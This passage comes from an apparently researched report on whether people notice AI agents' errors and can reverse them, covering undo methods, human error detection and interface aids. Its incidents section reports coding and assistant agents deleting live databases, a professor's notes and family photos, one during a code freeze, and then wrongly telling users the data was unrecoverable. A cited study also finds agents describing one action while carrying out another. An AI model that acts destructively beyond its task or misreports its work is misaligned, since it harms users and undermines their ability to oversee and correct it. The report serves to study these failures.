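| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 |

Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched, 67 were higher and six were lower. The review agreed with the registry on 58 of 68 tools in the two extreme classes but on only 17 of 80 in between. It is fairly easy to tell that reading a file changes nothing or that publishing a message is final, but much harder to tell whether somebody can restore a changed file, a booking or an access right.

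The sample deliberately included every tool in R1 and R2, so hard cases made up a much larger share of it than of the registry. If each class were weighted by its size in the registry, about 74% of the ratings would match. Most of those matches would come from tools that have no effect, which makes the figure less reassuring.

The disagreement about R1 matters most in practice because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something first and tell the user later. The review moved 15 of the 31 "restorable" tools to R2, 10 to R3 and five to R4. If the higher ratings are right, an agent that relied on the registry would make many changes without asking, and the user couldn't fully reverse them.

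Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to count things that might go wrong. For example, two people could agree on all the facts of Maya's cancelled review and still classify it differently. Under the classification rules, the class of a change with an incidental notification depends on whether someone can reverse the change itself. One person could apply that rule and put the cancellation in R1, because the calendar has a trash folder. The other could treat the notice to four colleagues as the main effect and choose R4.

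The review is weak evidence of how often independent experts would disagree. Sufi helped write the paper, and for 139 of the 148 tools, an AI proposed the rating and Sufi approved it in a batch with others. At least one proposal was wrong, because the AI rated a browser search tool R0 after overlooking an option that saves the results to a file. The match rate of 50.7% therefore doesn't measure the registry's accuracy, and two careful people working separately might agree more or less often than that.

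The registry's percentages are shares of tools, not of uses, and an agent might read 500 files for every message it sends. They also describe what happens when a tool works as requested, and don't estimate how often an agent makes the wrong request. The 21.5% in R4 therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of agents' mistakes are irreversible. Among the 203 tools that change something, 57% are labelled R4, but this figure also counts tools, and the labels are still drafts.

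Tool makers' labels are not enough to tell whether a tool's changes can be undone. The protocol lets makers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but has no label for a change that someone can compensate for. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels of 481 tools into their own classes, 118 tools got a different class from the one in the registry. Twenty tools that needed approval according to the registry would have run without it under the converted labels.

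### When restoring a file erases a colleague's work

Suppose the agenda for Maya's project review has a paragraph about the budget and another about the venue. At nine o'clock, the assistant wrongly changes the budget from $40,000 to $14,000. At eleven, Tom corrects the room number in the other paragraph. At noon, Maya notices the wrong budget and asks to undo the assistant's edit. Whether Tom's correction survives depends on how the software recovers the file.

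If the undo restores a snapshot, the whole file goes back to how it was before nine. The budget is right again, but the old room number is back too. The undo has created an error that neither of them is likely to notice, because Tom believes he has fixed the room number and Maya doesn't know he touched it.

Conditional recovery restores the saved version of a file only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. Here it stops because Tom has edited the file. His correction is preserved, but the wrong budget stays until Maya fixes it by hand.

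A three-way merge compares the file before the assistant's edit, the file just after it, and the current file. The comparison shows that the budget came from the assistant and the room number from somebody else, so the merge reverses the budget edit and keeps the room number. If Tom had rewritten the budget line, the merge couldn't separate his edit from the assistant's, and a person would have to sort out the file.

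Waghmare and Sufi tested all three methods on four versions of a text file, which differed in character set and line endings. The four versions always gave the same result:

| Later edit by someone else | Snapshot | Conditional recovery | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In a separate paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file as it is | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
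| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |

In another test, the software couldn't save a copy before making an edit, so it treated the edit as irreversible and held it back.

The merge does best in these tests, but it compares text, not meaning. Suppose Tom reads $14,000 and adds to the venue paragraph that the group will have to meet online because it can't afford a room. The merge would restore the $40,000 and keep his sentence, leaving an agenda that contradicts itself. The tests also applied the edits one after another, so they don't cover a colleague typing while the recovery runs.

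All three methods work less well the longer an error goes unnoticed. Each later edit adds to the work that restoring a snapshot would erase. Conditional recovery works only if Maya uses it before anyone else changes the file, and a merge becomes more likely to fail because it can't separate a later edit from the error. A team choosing among these methods should consider how long errors usually last before someone finds them. A snapshot is fine for a private file that Maya checks straight away.

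### Git, databases and browser drafts

Software developers tend to trust Git because it keeps a history of saved changes, called commits. Waghmare and Sufi tested the registry's undo for a commit, which moves the project back by one commit. It worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When another contributor had added a commit afterwards, the undo removed that commit and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on the disk, but the project's history now ended with the agent's mistake. A check prevented this by blocking the undo when the agent's commit was not the latest.

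Another failure was harder to see. If the agent committed during a Git merge of two branches, undoing the commit restored the files and the history but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress. The registry had listed commits as restorable without that exception.

In SQLite, a widely used database program, the agent created a table and someone then added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action deleted the table and the row with it. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so the undo would have passed a test that only compared those two states. Waghmare and Sufi argue that a recovery test should check both that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work is still there.

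SQLite's rollback command could not undo a wrong update because the agent's tool had already committed the change by the time it finished. Saving the old value and restoring it only if the row still held the agent's value worked better. This preserved later changes, whether to that row or to others.

Browsers gave the most uneven results. The researchers typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and then reopened it with the browser's own command:

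| Where the draft was | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Restored | Restored | Lost |
| Plain text box that the page saved after every change | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Editor with formatting, not saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Restarting the whole browser lost the unsaved text in Chromium and Firefox too. The researchers tested neither a restart in Safari nor drafts stored on a server. They also controlled Safari differently from the other two, so the browser itself may not explain the whole difference.

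An agent that closes a tab takes the same action in each row, but the result depends on how the page is built. Users usually can't tell in advance whether a page saves drafts, and an agent probably can't either. No single class for "close tab" would be right for all of these cases.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these tests to check particular claims about recovery and used small artificial files. The results prove that undo can fail in these ways, but they don't show how often it does.

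### Agents that deleted real data

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), it then told him that a rollback wouldn't work. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit had called a rollback impossible and said that every version of the database was gone. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

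Lemkin had noticed the deletion while it could still be reversed, but the third premise, that the person finds the control and uses it, nearly failed. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. A rollback also discards everything done after the chosen checkpoint, so the longer a user keeps working in the belief that recovery is impossible, the more work a later rollback will erase. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing improvements to the rollback system and a separation between test and live databases.

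In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. While he was at lunch, it deleted a year of notes on constitutional law and his current syllabus. It left a message admitting the deletion and, according to PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), telling him that the files were beyond recovery. But Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he got them back through Dropbox.

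The third premise was again the weak one, because the agent's message gave Baude a reason to stop looking. An agent's report on whether recovery is possible is itself an AI output, and in both cases the report was wrong. Someone who gets such a message should check the version history, the backups and the storage provider before accepting the loss.

In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. It did this with a single command to the company's cloud provider, Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that Railway asked for no confirmation, and that the backups were deleted too because they were on the same storage volume as the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

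PocketOS could not undo the deletion of its database because the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface. In Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab explains that such deletions took effect at once, while those made on the company's website could be reversed for 48 hours. Railway later recovered the data, and it now keeps all deleted volumes for 48 hours.

Other Railway customers got different answers. In *Postgres volume lost*, a thread on the company's help forum about a deletion on 13 April, an employee replied that a volume deleted through the API could not be recovered. After the PocketOS rescue, a customer who had accidentally deleted a database's contents, but not its volume, asked for the same help. The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that the cases were very different, because Railway keeps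 snapshots in case someone deletes a whole volume.

How a file is deleted can matter just as much on a home computer. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that Anthropic's Claude Cowork deleted more than 15,000 family photos with a terminal command, which bypassed the Trash folder. Apple's support staff helped the owner restore them through an iCloud Drive feature. A user who knows that deleted files go to the Trash may reasonably expect files an agent deletes by mistake to be there too.

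These incidents provide little evidence about the first premise, because a missing database or folder is hard to overlook. Baude had also received a message explaining what had happened. If Claude had instead put 20 wrong page numbers in his notes and reported that the job was done, he might not have found out until a student couldn't find a passage, and by then Dropbox might have deleted the earlier version.

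## Whether people notice errors in AI output

Many errors are less obvious than a missing database. Long before AI assistants existed, psychologists were studying how people discover errors, but mostly errors that those people had made themselves.

### How people find their own errors

The psychologist James Reason argued in *The detection of errors*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Human Error*, that people will keep making errors however well anyone understands the causes, so it matters how they detect and recover from them. He also sorted errors by the stage at which they arise. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) illustrates his categories with the example of making coffee. Absent-mindedly pouring milk into the machine instead of water is a slip, because the plan is good but badly carried out. Forgetting to make the coffee is a lapse. Boiling the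 water before putting it in the machine is a mistake, because the plan itself is wrong.

People find errors by comparing their actions, or the results, with what they intended, often by monitoring or checking their own work. A typist can feel a wrong keystroke without looking at the screen. Allwood studied people solving statistics problems and described a "standard check", in which they looked over their work without suspecting anything in particular. In the other episodes he described, people compared the result with what they already knew, or something about it seemed odd to them.

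People also discover errors when a result surprises them. Sellen collected nearly 600 everyday slips and mistakes for the diary study *Detection of Everyday Errors*. She grouped the errors by whether people noticed them from the action itself, from its outcome, or because something prevented the next step, as when the wrong key won't open a door.

If neither of these works, someone else may point out the error. People need this help most with mistakes, because a person following a wrong plan sees what they expected. In the Flight Safety Foundation's account of Reason's work, mistakes "can pass unnoticed for long periods". Omissions are also hard to detect, even when they are slips.

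### Why it is harder when an AI did the work

In one respect, Maya should find her assistant's errors more easily than her own. When the assistant misreads Tom's message and cancels the review, it makes the equivalent of a mistake, because it carries out a wrong plan correctly. Maya doesn't share that plan, so she sees it as an outsider. Blavier and colleagues cite a study in which observers noticed other people's mistakes more easily than other people's slips. Observers also did better if they were experts and were watching when the error happened. Maya isn't watching if the agent works while she is in a meeting.

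Delegating the work weakens each way of finding errors. Maya has no memory of cancelling the review, so she won't later wonder whether she should have. To check, she has to read the assistant's account of what it did, and that account may be wrong. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of agents on multi-step tasks, the agents' most common error was describing one action and carrying out another.

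Maya is also less likely to see a result that surprises her. According to Sellen, people detect an error from its outcome only if they have some expectation of the result, can perceive the effects, pay enough attention and connect the surprise with the action that caused it. Someone who says "please sort it out" has only a vague expectation of the result. The effects appear in other people's inboxes, and if Maya does notice a gap in Thursday's calendar, she may assume that a colleague cancelled.

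People can overlook an error even while watching an AI agent work. In *When Should Users Check?*, participants saw the agent continue after its first error and expected it to correct itself later, so they overlooked where the error had occurred.

That leaves being told. But Maya's colleagues receive a polite notice from her account and have no reason to question it.

### Automation bias and the effect of past success

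Research on automation describes other problems besides automation bias. Complacency leads people to monitor a system less closely, and people who are no longer involved in the work may lose track of what is going on. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to take over.

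Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same applies to AI agents, and that using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. This is a position paper, and there is less evidence for its claim about lasting loss of skill than for the claim that people often accept wrong output.

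Checking less can be rational, since a good record is a reason to trust a system. But the record a user sees includes only the errors she noticed. If an assistant gets 10% of its replies wrong and she catches half of those errors, its error rate looks like 5% to her. She may then reduce her checking to a level that would suit an assistant that made half as many errors.

Wang and colleagues found incidents in which supervision of highly autonomous agents lapsed while the agents were still performing as expected, before any error had prompted people to look more closely.

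### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how often people find errors in an agent's work when nothing signals them. All 36 participants knew basic Python programming, and most rated themselves intermediate. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and visibly failing code for the third. The order varied between participants.

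Participants had to get the code through automatic checks before handing it over. The checks caught the visible failures, which also came with a comment that exposed the problem, but not the silent defects. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, so passing them didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

In one task, the code had to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal it, and testing a cancelled charge would not.

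Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The researchers traced what happened in every case:

| What the participant did | Cases | Defect resolved? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 | No |
| Checked in general terms, for example by asking the agent to check its code | 23 | No |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 | No |
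| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize what it meant | 5 | No |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 | No |
| Ran a relevant test, recognized the defect and fixed it | 26 | Yes |
| Fixed the defect without such a test, in at least one case by reading the code | 2 | Yes |

Participants did more than the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but most of that checking did not lead to a repair. In 23 cases, the checking was too general to reveal the defect. One participant reported mostly copying the instructions and asking the agent to handle unusual cases. Another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, as it was supposed to, and found the defect by testing that.

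In 39 of the 43 failures, the participant had not recognized the defect, so better tools for editing or undoing the code would have made no difference. The other four happened after the participant had recognized it. The argument from reversibility assumes first that the person notices the error, and that premise failed far more often than the later ones.

### Confidence was a poor guide

The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had resolved a silent defect in the code. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) in which they left the defect in. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they resolved the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94, respectively.

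Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings weren't necessarily more thorough than others.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Longer checking probably helped, but part of the difference must be time spent fixing the code. When they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62%, compared with 43%). They may have been reading or thinking, so software that measures attention by keystrokes could count careful review as inactivity. The researchers also recorded eye movements and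 heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished success from failure.

Programming skill seems to have mattered. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Heavy users might have done worse if using agents weakens people's ability to oversee them, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, but a single session with 36 people isn't enough to determine long-term effects.

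### What improved detection

The share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 27.8% in the first round (10 of 36) to 51.4% in the second (18 of 35). They didn't check more often, but their checks became more useful:

| Stage reached | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory tests | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Tested a risk relevant to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
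| Produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognized the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |

Once the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, the gains in recognizing and resolving defects were statistically significant, but those in relevant testing and producing evidence were not.

Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. One participant had thought all three were fine and, after learning that one of them had failed, suspected "there might be a trap in the questions". This feedback may well help, but the study had no comparison group without it, so practice could explain some of the gain. People also rarely get such feedback in ordinary work, where nobody would promptly tell Maya that she had missed a wrong cancellation.

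The researchers also suggest that a visible failure makes people check more closely for a short time, and that a single success can undo the effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between.

The 9% figure rests on just six people, most of whom contributed two cases each. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round resolved 14 of 36 silent defects, or 39%. If the effect of a failure merely wore off, the rate should have returned to about that level. The 50% rate straight after a failure isn't far above 39% either. The difference between the 50% and 9% groups remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty, but with so few people, chance could still account for much of it. The researchers call the finding suggestive.

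### How far the experiment applies to other work

The 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the task with refunds but only 8% in a task where the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back.

Errors would be harder to detect in real projects, which are larger and have less tidy errors. A lower error rate would also make detection harder, because two of every three pieces of code in this experiment were faulty, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. But developers have more at stake in their own projects and know more about them. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and didn't seem to deserve as much effort.

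People also miss errors outside programming. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, 639 people working on AI-assisted student writing caught an average of 54% of 12 planted errors, which were fabricated citations, logical fallacies and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. The averages in the four groups ranged from 51% to 61%. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies and the testers who saw dangerous commands caught a smaller share. Because the errors, instructions and stakes differed, these results don't establish a general detection rate.

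### What people say about checking

In surveys, most people say they check AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States by researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. In it, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. An open question asked whether people checked the results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never checked.

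About a quarter said they compared the output with other sources, such as search engines or the links the AI supplied. People who didn't check said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted AI, or that checking would cancel out the time they had saved. Some had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the system.

These answers may be honest. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people went beyond the compulsory checks in 92% of cases, so they could have accurately reported that they checked. They still resolved only 39% of the silent defects. Asking people whether they check can't show whether their checks would catch the errors that matter. A reader who looks up one date in a long answer could give the same reply as one who verifies every claim.

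Of those who answered, 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. This works for absurd answers and saves a lot of effort. But Kelley and colleagues point out that people who wait for something suspicious may not check at all when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot.

### When people know they are looking for errors

People may miss errors because they don't look, or because they look and can't tell. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) largely removed the first explanation by asking participants only to judge whether AI-written assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result, for example that a list is in order. The participants were 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals,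 who saw the assertions alongside short functions.

Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly. In the most extreme case, which involved finding the elements that two lists have in common, 92% accepted a correct assertion but only 10% rejected an incorrect one that looked plausible.

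Participants were also quicker to accept an incorrect assertion than to reject one, taking 97 seconds on average to accept and 123 seconds to reject. Some assertions came with a plain English explanation, but this didn't improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required made people more confident than no explanation did, and less accurate than a complete explanation did.

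These results imply that a reviewer's approval is only weak evidence that an AI's assertion is correct. A reviewer with the accuracy found in this study would approve 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones. If 90% of the AI's assertions were correct, about 93% of the approved ones would be correct, so approval would raise the probability of correctness by only three percentage points. The reviewer would also reject about a quarter of the correct assertions.

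AI models had actually made these errors, unlike the defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. But the models were GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and newer ones may make different errors. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experienced programmers did better, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues found a link with programming skill. The findings may differ because judging a single dense line of logic is a different task from testing a whole function.

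When 10 other programmers thought aloud while assessing similar assertions, most of those who suspected an error confirmed it by finding an example that the assertion got wrong. Those who relied on intuition were wrong in seven of 12 cases, and intuition played a part in most of the 11 wrong answers overall.

### How long it takes to notice

An undo window has to last until the person notices the error, so designers need to know how long that takes. No published study appears to have measured this for AI output. The 10.8 minutes in the silent-defect experiment is the time participants spent on a whole task, including the repair, and the experiment couldn't record any errors they noticed the next day. Public incident records are unlikely to provide these measurements because, as Wang and colleagues note, they document the interaction between people and AI unevenly.

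The closest figures are for how long people take to notice their own errors. Saward (2017), in *Individual Latent Error Detection (I-LED) in UK Naval Aircraft Maintenance*, collected accounts from Royal Navy aircraft engineers who had finished a job and later realized, without a formal check or a colleague's help, that they had made a mistake, such as forgetting to tighten bolts or leaving a rag behind an engine. In the 42 reports with usable times, the average delay was 201 minutes. About 60% of the engineers noticed within an hour and 70% within two hours. Saward excluded one report of a nine-day delay from the analysis as an outlier.

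Many undo windows are much shorter than the time most of these engineers took to notice anything. Gmail's lasts five seconds by default and 30 seconds at most. A two-hour window would have been long enough for about 70% of the engineers. The 48 hours that Railway now keeps deleted volumes, or the 30 days that Google Calendar keeps deleted events, would have been long enough for nearly all of them.

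But these percentages include only errors that the engineers eventually noticed. If people noticed half of all errors, and 70% of those within two hours, a two-hour window would cover 35% of all errors. Even a month-long window could cover at most 50%.

Errors in AI output may well take longer to notice than people's own errors. Of the 48 engineers, 33 discovered the error because they thought back over their work, they felt doubt, or it came to mind. All of these depend on remembering the job. Most of the others noticed because of something they came across. One, for example, saw a spanner while returning his tools and remembered the bolts. Maya might come across the empty slot in her calendar, but she has no memory of the cancellation to make her uneasy.

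Delays probably also vary greatly between errors. A review by MITRE, a US research organization, describes a 1967 experiment in which people used a control to keep a signal on target while researchers changed how the control responded. The time people took to detect the changes varied widely, and the review suggests that it depends heavily on how noticeable a failure is. An average for all AI errors would therefore be of limited use in choosing a window for a particular product.

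If a company used its logs to measure how long users take to notice errors, timing the gap between an agent's action and the user's undo, it would miss every error noticed after the undo button stopped working. If Maya's assistant allowed 30 seconds, every recorded undo would come within 30 seconds, and the company might conclude that the window was long enough. To find out how many errors people notice later or never, it would have to check a sample of finished actions itself and ask users when they first realized something was wrong.

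## Interface features meant to help people notice errors

A longer undo window helps only people who eventually notice the error. Designers can also try to make errors easier to notice, for example by shading words that may be wrong or listing what an agent changed. But such a feature can make people more confident, or slow them down, without helping them find more errors. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to include wrong output in their tests and count how often people catch it.

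| Feature | What the person gets | Effect on catching wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty highlighting | Shading on words the model was unsure of | A large gain in one favourable test, but none in others |
| Edit highlighting | Shading on passages people are likely to change | More edits to the marked passages, but no significant gain in accuracy |
| Change display | A before-and-after comparison, or a list of actions and their effects | Fewer unsafe approvals when a prompt gave more context |
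| Tests with stated gaps | A list of requirements that no test covers | Untested |
| Cognitive forcing | A question or a delay before the AI's answer | Less acceptance of wrong advice, but people may dislike it |
| Planted errors | An occasional deliberate mistake | Useful for measuring attention, but untested as a way to improve it |

### Marking words the model was unsure of

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Software can shade the tokens that had a low probability, in the hope that readers will check those first.

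*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports the best result for this approach. In its second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length. The tool mostly answered the first two questions correctly. On the third, it often reported a very small cargo space for a large car, because it used the figure with the rear seats up.

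One group saw plain text. A second saw figures in red if the model had given those figures a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable figures in green. On the third question, 26% of the first group chose the right car, compared with 53% of the second group and 58% of the third group.

The coloured highlights helped by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among those who had first asked for the whole comparison at once, 15 of 31 with highlights asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without. This took extra time, but people rated the tool about as highly with highlights as without.

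The set-up favoured the highlights, though. The researchers arranged the third question so that the model would be unsure of the wrong figure, and they supplied the right figures for all later queries, so people who asked again got the right answer. Even under these conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw highlights chose the wrong car. Maya's assistant, by contrast, might repeat its mistake just as confidently if she asked again whether Tom wanted the review cancelled.

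A low probability often has nothing to do with an error. Maya's assistant could start a reply with "Hi Tom", "Hello Tom" or "Thanks, Tom". Each may be fairly improbable because the others are just as good, so the software would shade a harmless greeting. If the assistant has misunderstood Tom, it may also give the sentence cancelling the review a high probability, and the software would leave that sentence unshaded. *SpanUQ* (2026), which estimates uncertainty for individual passages, describes a similar problem with methods that look for inconsistency between a model's answers. These methods find the least uncertainty when the model repeats the same false claim every time.

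### Marking passages that people are likely to edit

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this kind of shading with highlights on code that programmers would probably need to change. Thirty programmers each corrected three short pieces of faulty AI-written code, with up to 10 minutes per piece. Each programmer saw one piece with no highlights, one with improbable tokens highlighted, and one with likely edits highlighted.

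| | No highlights | Improbable tokens marked | Likely edits marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers were significantly faster when the interface marked likely edits than when it marked improbable tokens. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference fell just short of significance. The differences in tests passed weren't significant. The time limit cut off many attempts, so this small study could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy.

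When tokens likely to be edited were highlighted, people changed 65% of them, compared with about 47% without highlights. Highlighting improbable tokens raised the share changed only from 23% to 26%. One participant found the probability highlights so frequent that he ignored them as noise.

Finding out what people are likely to edit is difficult. Vasconcelos and colleagues had other programmers fix the same code beforehand and marked whatever at least four out of six had changed. A product that generates new output each time can't do this, so it would have to learn from records of past edits.

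Those records contain only the errors that people noticed. Most physicians in the simulation with AI-drafted replies missed the diabetic ketoacidosis, so a system trained on their edits would probably leave a similar draft unmarked. Edit highlighting may therefore work best for errors that many people already catch, unless experts with more time provide the training examples.

### Whether people neglect the unmarked text

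*SpanUQ* warns that someone who sees a few highlighted passages may assume the software has checked the rest. It recommends telling users that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee correctness, but it didn't test whether users make this assumption or whether such a notice helps.

The study by Vasconcelos and colleagues gives no sign that programmers neglected unmarked code when likely edits were highlighted. With highlights, they left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens unchanged, compared with 79.3% of all tokens without highlights. These figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes the faulty tokens that the highlights would have marked. Those tokens made up about 23% of the code, and programmers without highlights left 53.5% of them unchanged. That implies that they left about 87% of the other tokens unchanged, almost the same as with highlights.

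One task gives some reason for concern, because deleting the only highlighted character made the code pass the supplied tests but left a rare case wrong. Three of the nine people who had likely edits highlighted made this mistake, as did two of the 11 who had no highlights. The three with highlights submitted their faulty code after 6.8 minutes on average, and the two without after 7.5. These groups are too small to show that the highlights caused the differences.

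### Displays that change confidence but not accuracy

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty helps people judge an AI's answers. In the study, 192 people saw eight difficult medical questions with AI answers. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

| What participants saw | Agreed with wrong AI answers | Final answers correct |
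|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on individual words | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the uncertainty displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading on words significantly increased agreement with the AI overall, from 67.4% to 73.0%. People who saw a score for each step were less confident in their own answers than people without uncertainty information, but they searched the web for fewer questions (24.7% compared with 34.2%).

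The researchers suggest that people judged reliability by the step scores instead of consulting other sources. That would be reasonable if the scores were accurate, but language models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The experiment is therefore evidence against displaying the uncertainty estimates in common use, but more accurate ones might help more.

However, better highlights may not be enough. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators edited machine translations into Italian or Dutch. Some saw highlights based on what other professionals had changed in the same text, and others saw automatic highlights or none. No type of highlight made translators consistently faster. Two thirds of the translators with highlights were slower on biomedical texts than they had been without them, by up to a factor of two, and two thirds were faster on social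 media posts, by up to a factor of three. Only three translators per language worked with each type of highlight, so individual differences could easily hide a modest benefit.

People may also dislike uncertainty highlighting. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared it with other ways of helping people decide when to rely on AI, and it was the only one that participants rated significantly lower than the unmodified version in every category.

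Showing people the evidence for an answer has had mixed results. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023), background information made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but more confident when their own judgment was wrong. Highlighting the important parts of that information didn't improve results further. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers with the supporting facts highlighted. They recognized 84% of the correct answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, and the highlights tended to make them believe that an answer was right.

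Contradictions within an answer might be a better warning sign. In a think-aloud study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants' final answers agreed with ChatGPT in nine of the 13 cases where its first response was wrong. One participant who noticed inconsistencies asked further questions and reached the right answer. Marking contradictions is worth testing, but a single case can't show that it would help.

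### Showing what changed

After an agent has finished, Maya could read either "I've sorted out Thursday" or "Project review, Thursday 3 pm: scheduled → cancelled. Notices sent to four people." The second version gives her something specific to compare with what she wanted.

The best evidence for this kind of detail comes from prompts shown before an action. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions when the prompt gave more context, but took longer to decide. These reviewers knew they had to judge each action, whereas someone who gets a summary afterwards may not open it.

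A complete record of an agent's actions can be too long to be useful. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants found it cumbersome to review the actions. People working with the agent ended up with the wrong result in one of nine attempts at one task, five of 10 at another and 10 of 12 at a third. Many concentrated on the final result, and some checked only if it looked wrong. The study had no comparison group without the record, so it doesn't show whether the record helped.

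Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent complete a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. This could make it easier to notice errors that are visible only when the changes are seen together, such as a new meeting time that doesn't match the room booking. They didn't test the recommendation.

An agent may also give a misleading account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking its summaries against the raw action log. A designer could avoid some of these problems by generating the list of changes from the calendar's records. But even an accurate list doesn't show omissions, such as failing to ask Tom for his budget figures.

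### Tests that state what they leave unchecked

In the silent-defect experiment, a general warning about the limits of the automatic checks didn't stop everyone from relying on them. One participant said of the supplied test cases and the compulsory check, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

Dissanayake and colleagues propose that software show what a passed check establishes and highlight the requirements the check didn't test. In their task with membership charges, the screen might show "Tested: approved charges. Not tested: refunds." This could help people whose checking was too general by showing them where to look. In the five cases where people produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognize it, they would have needed more help, such as seeing the expected total next to the actual one.

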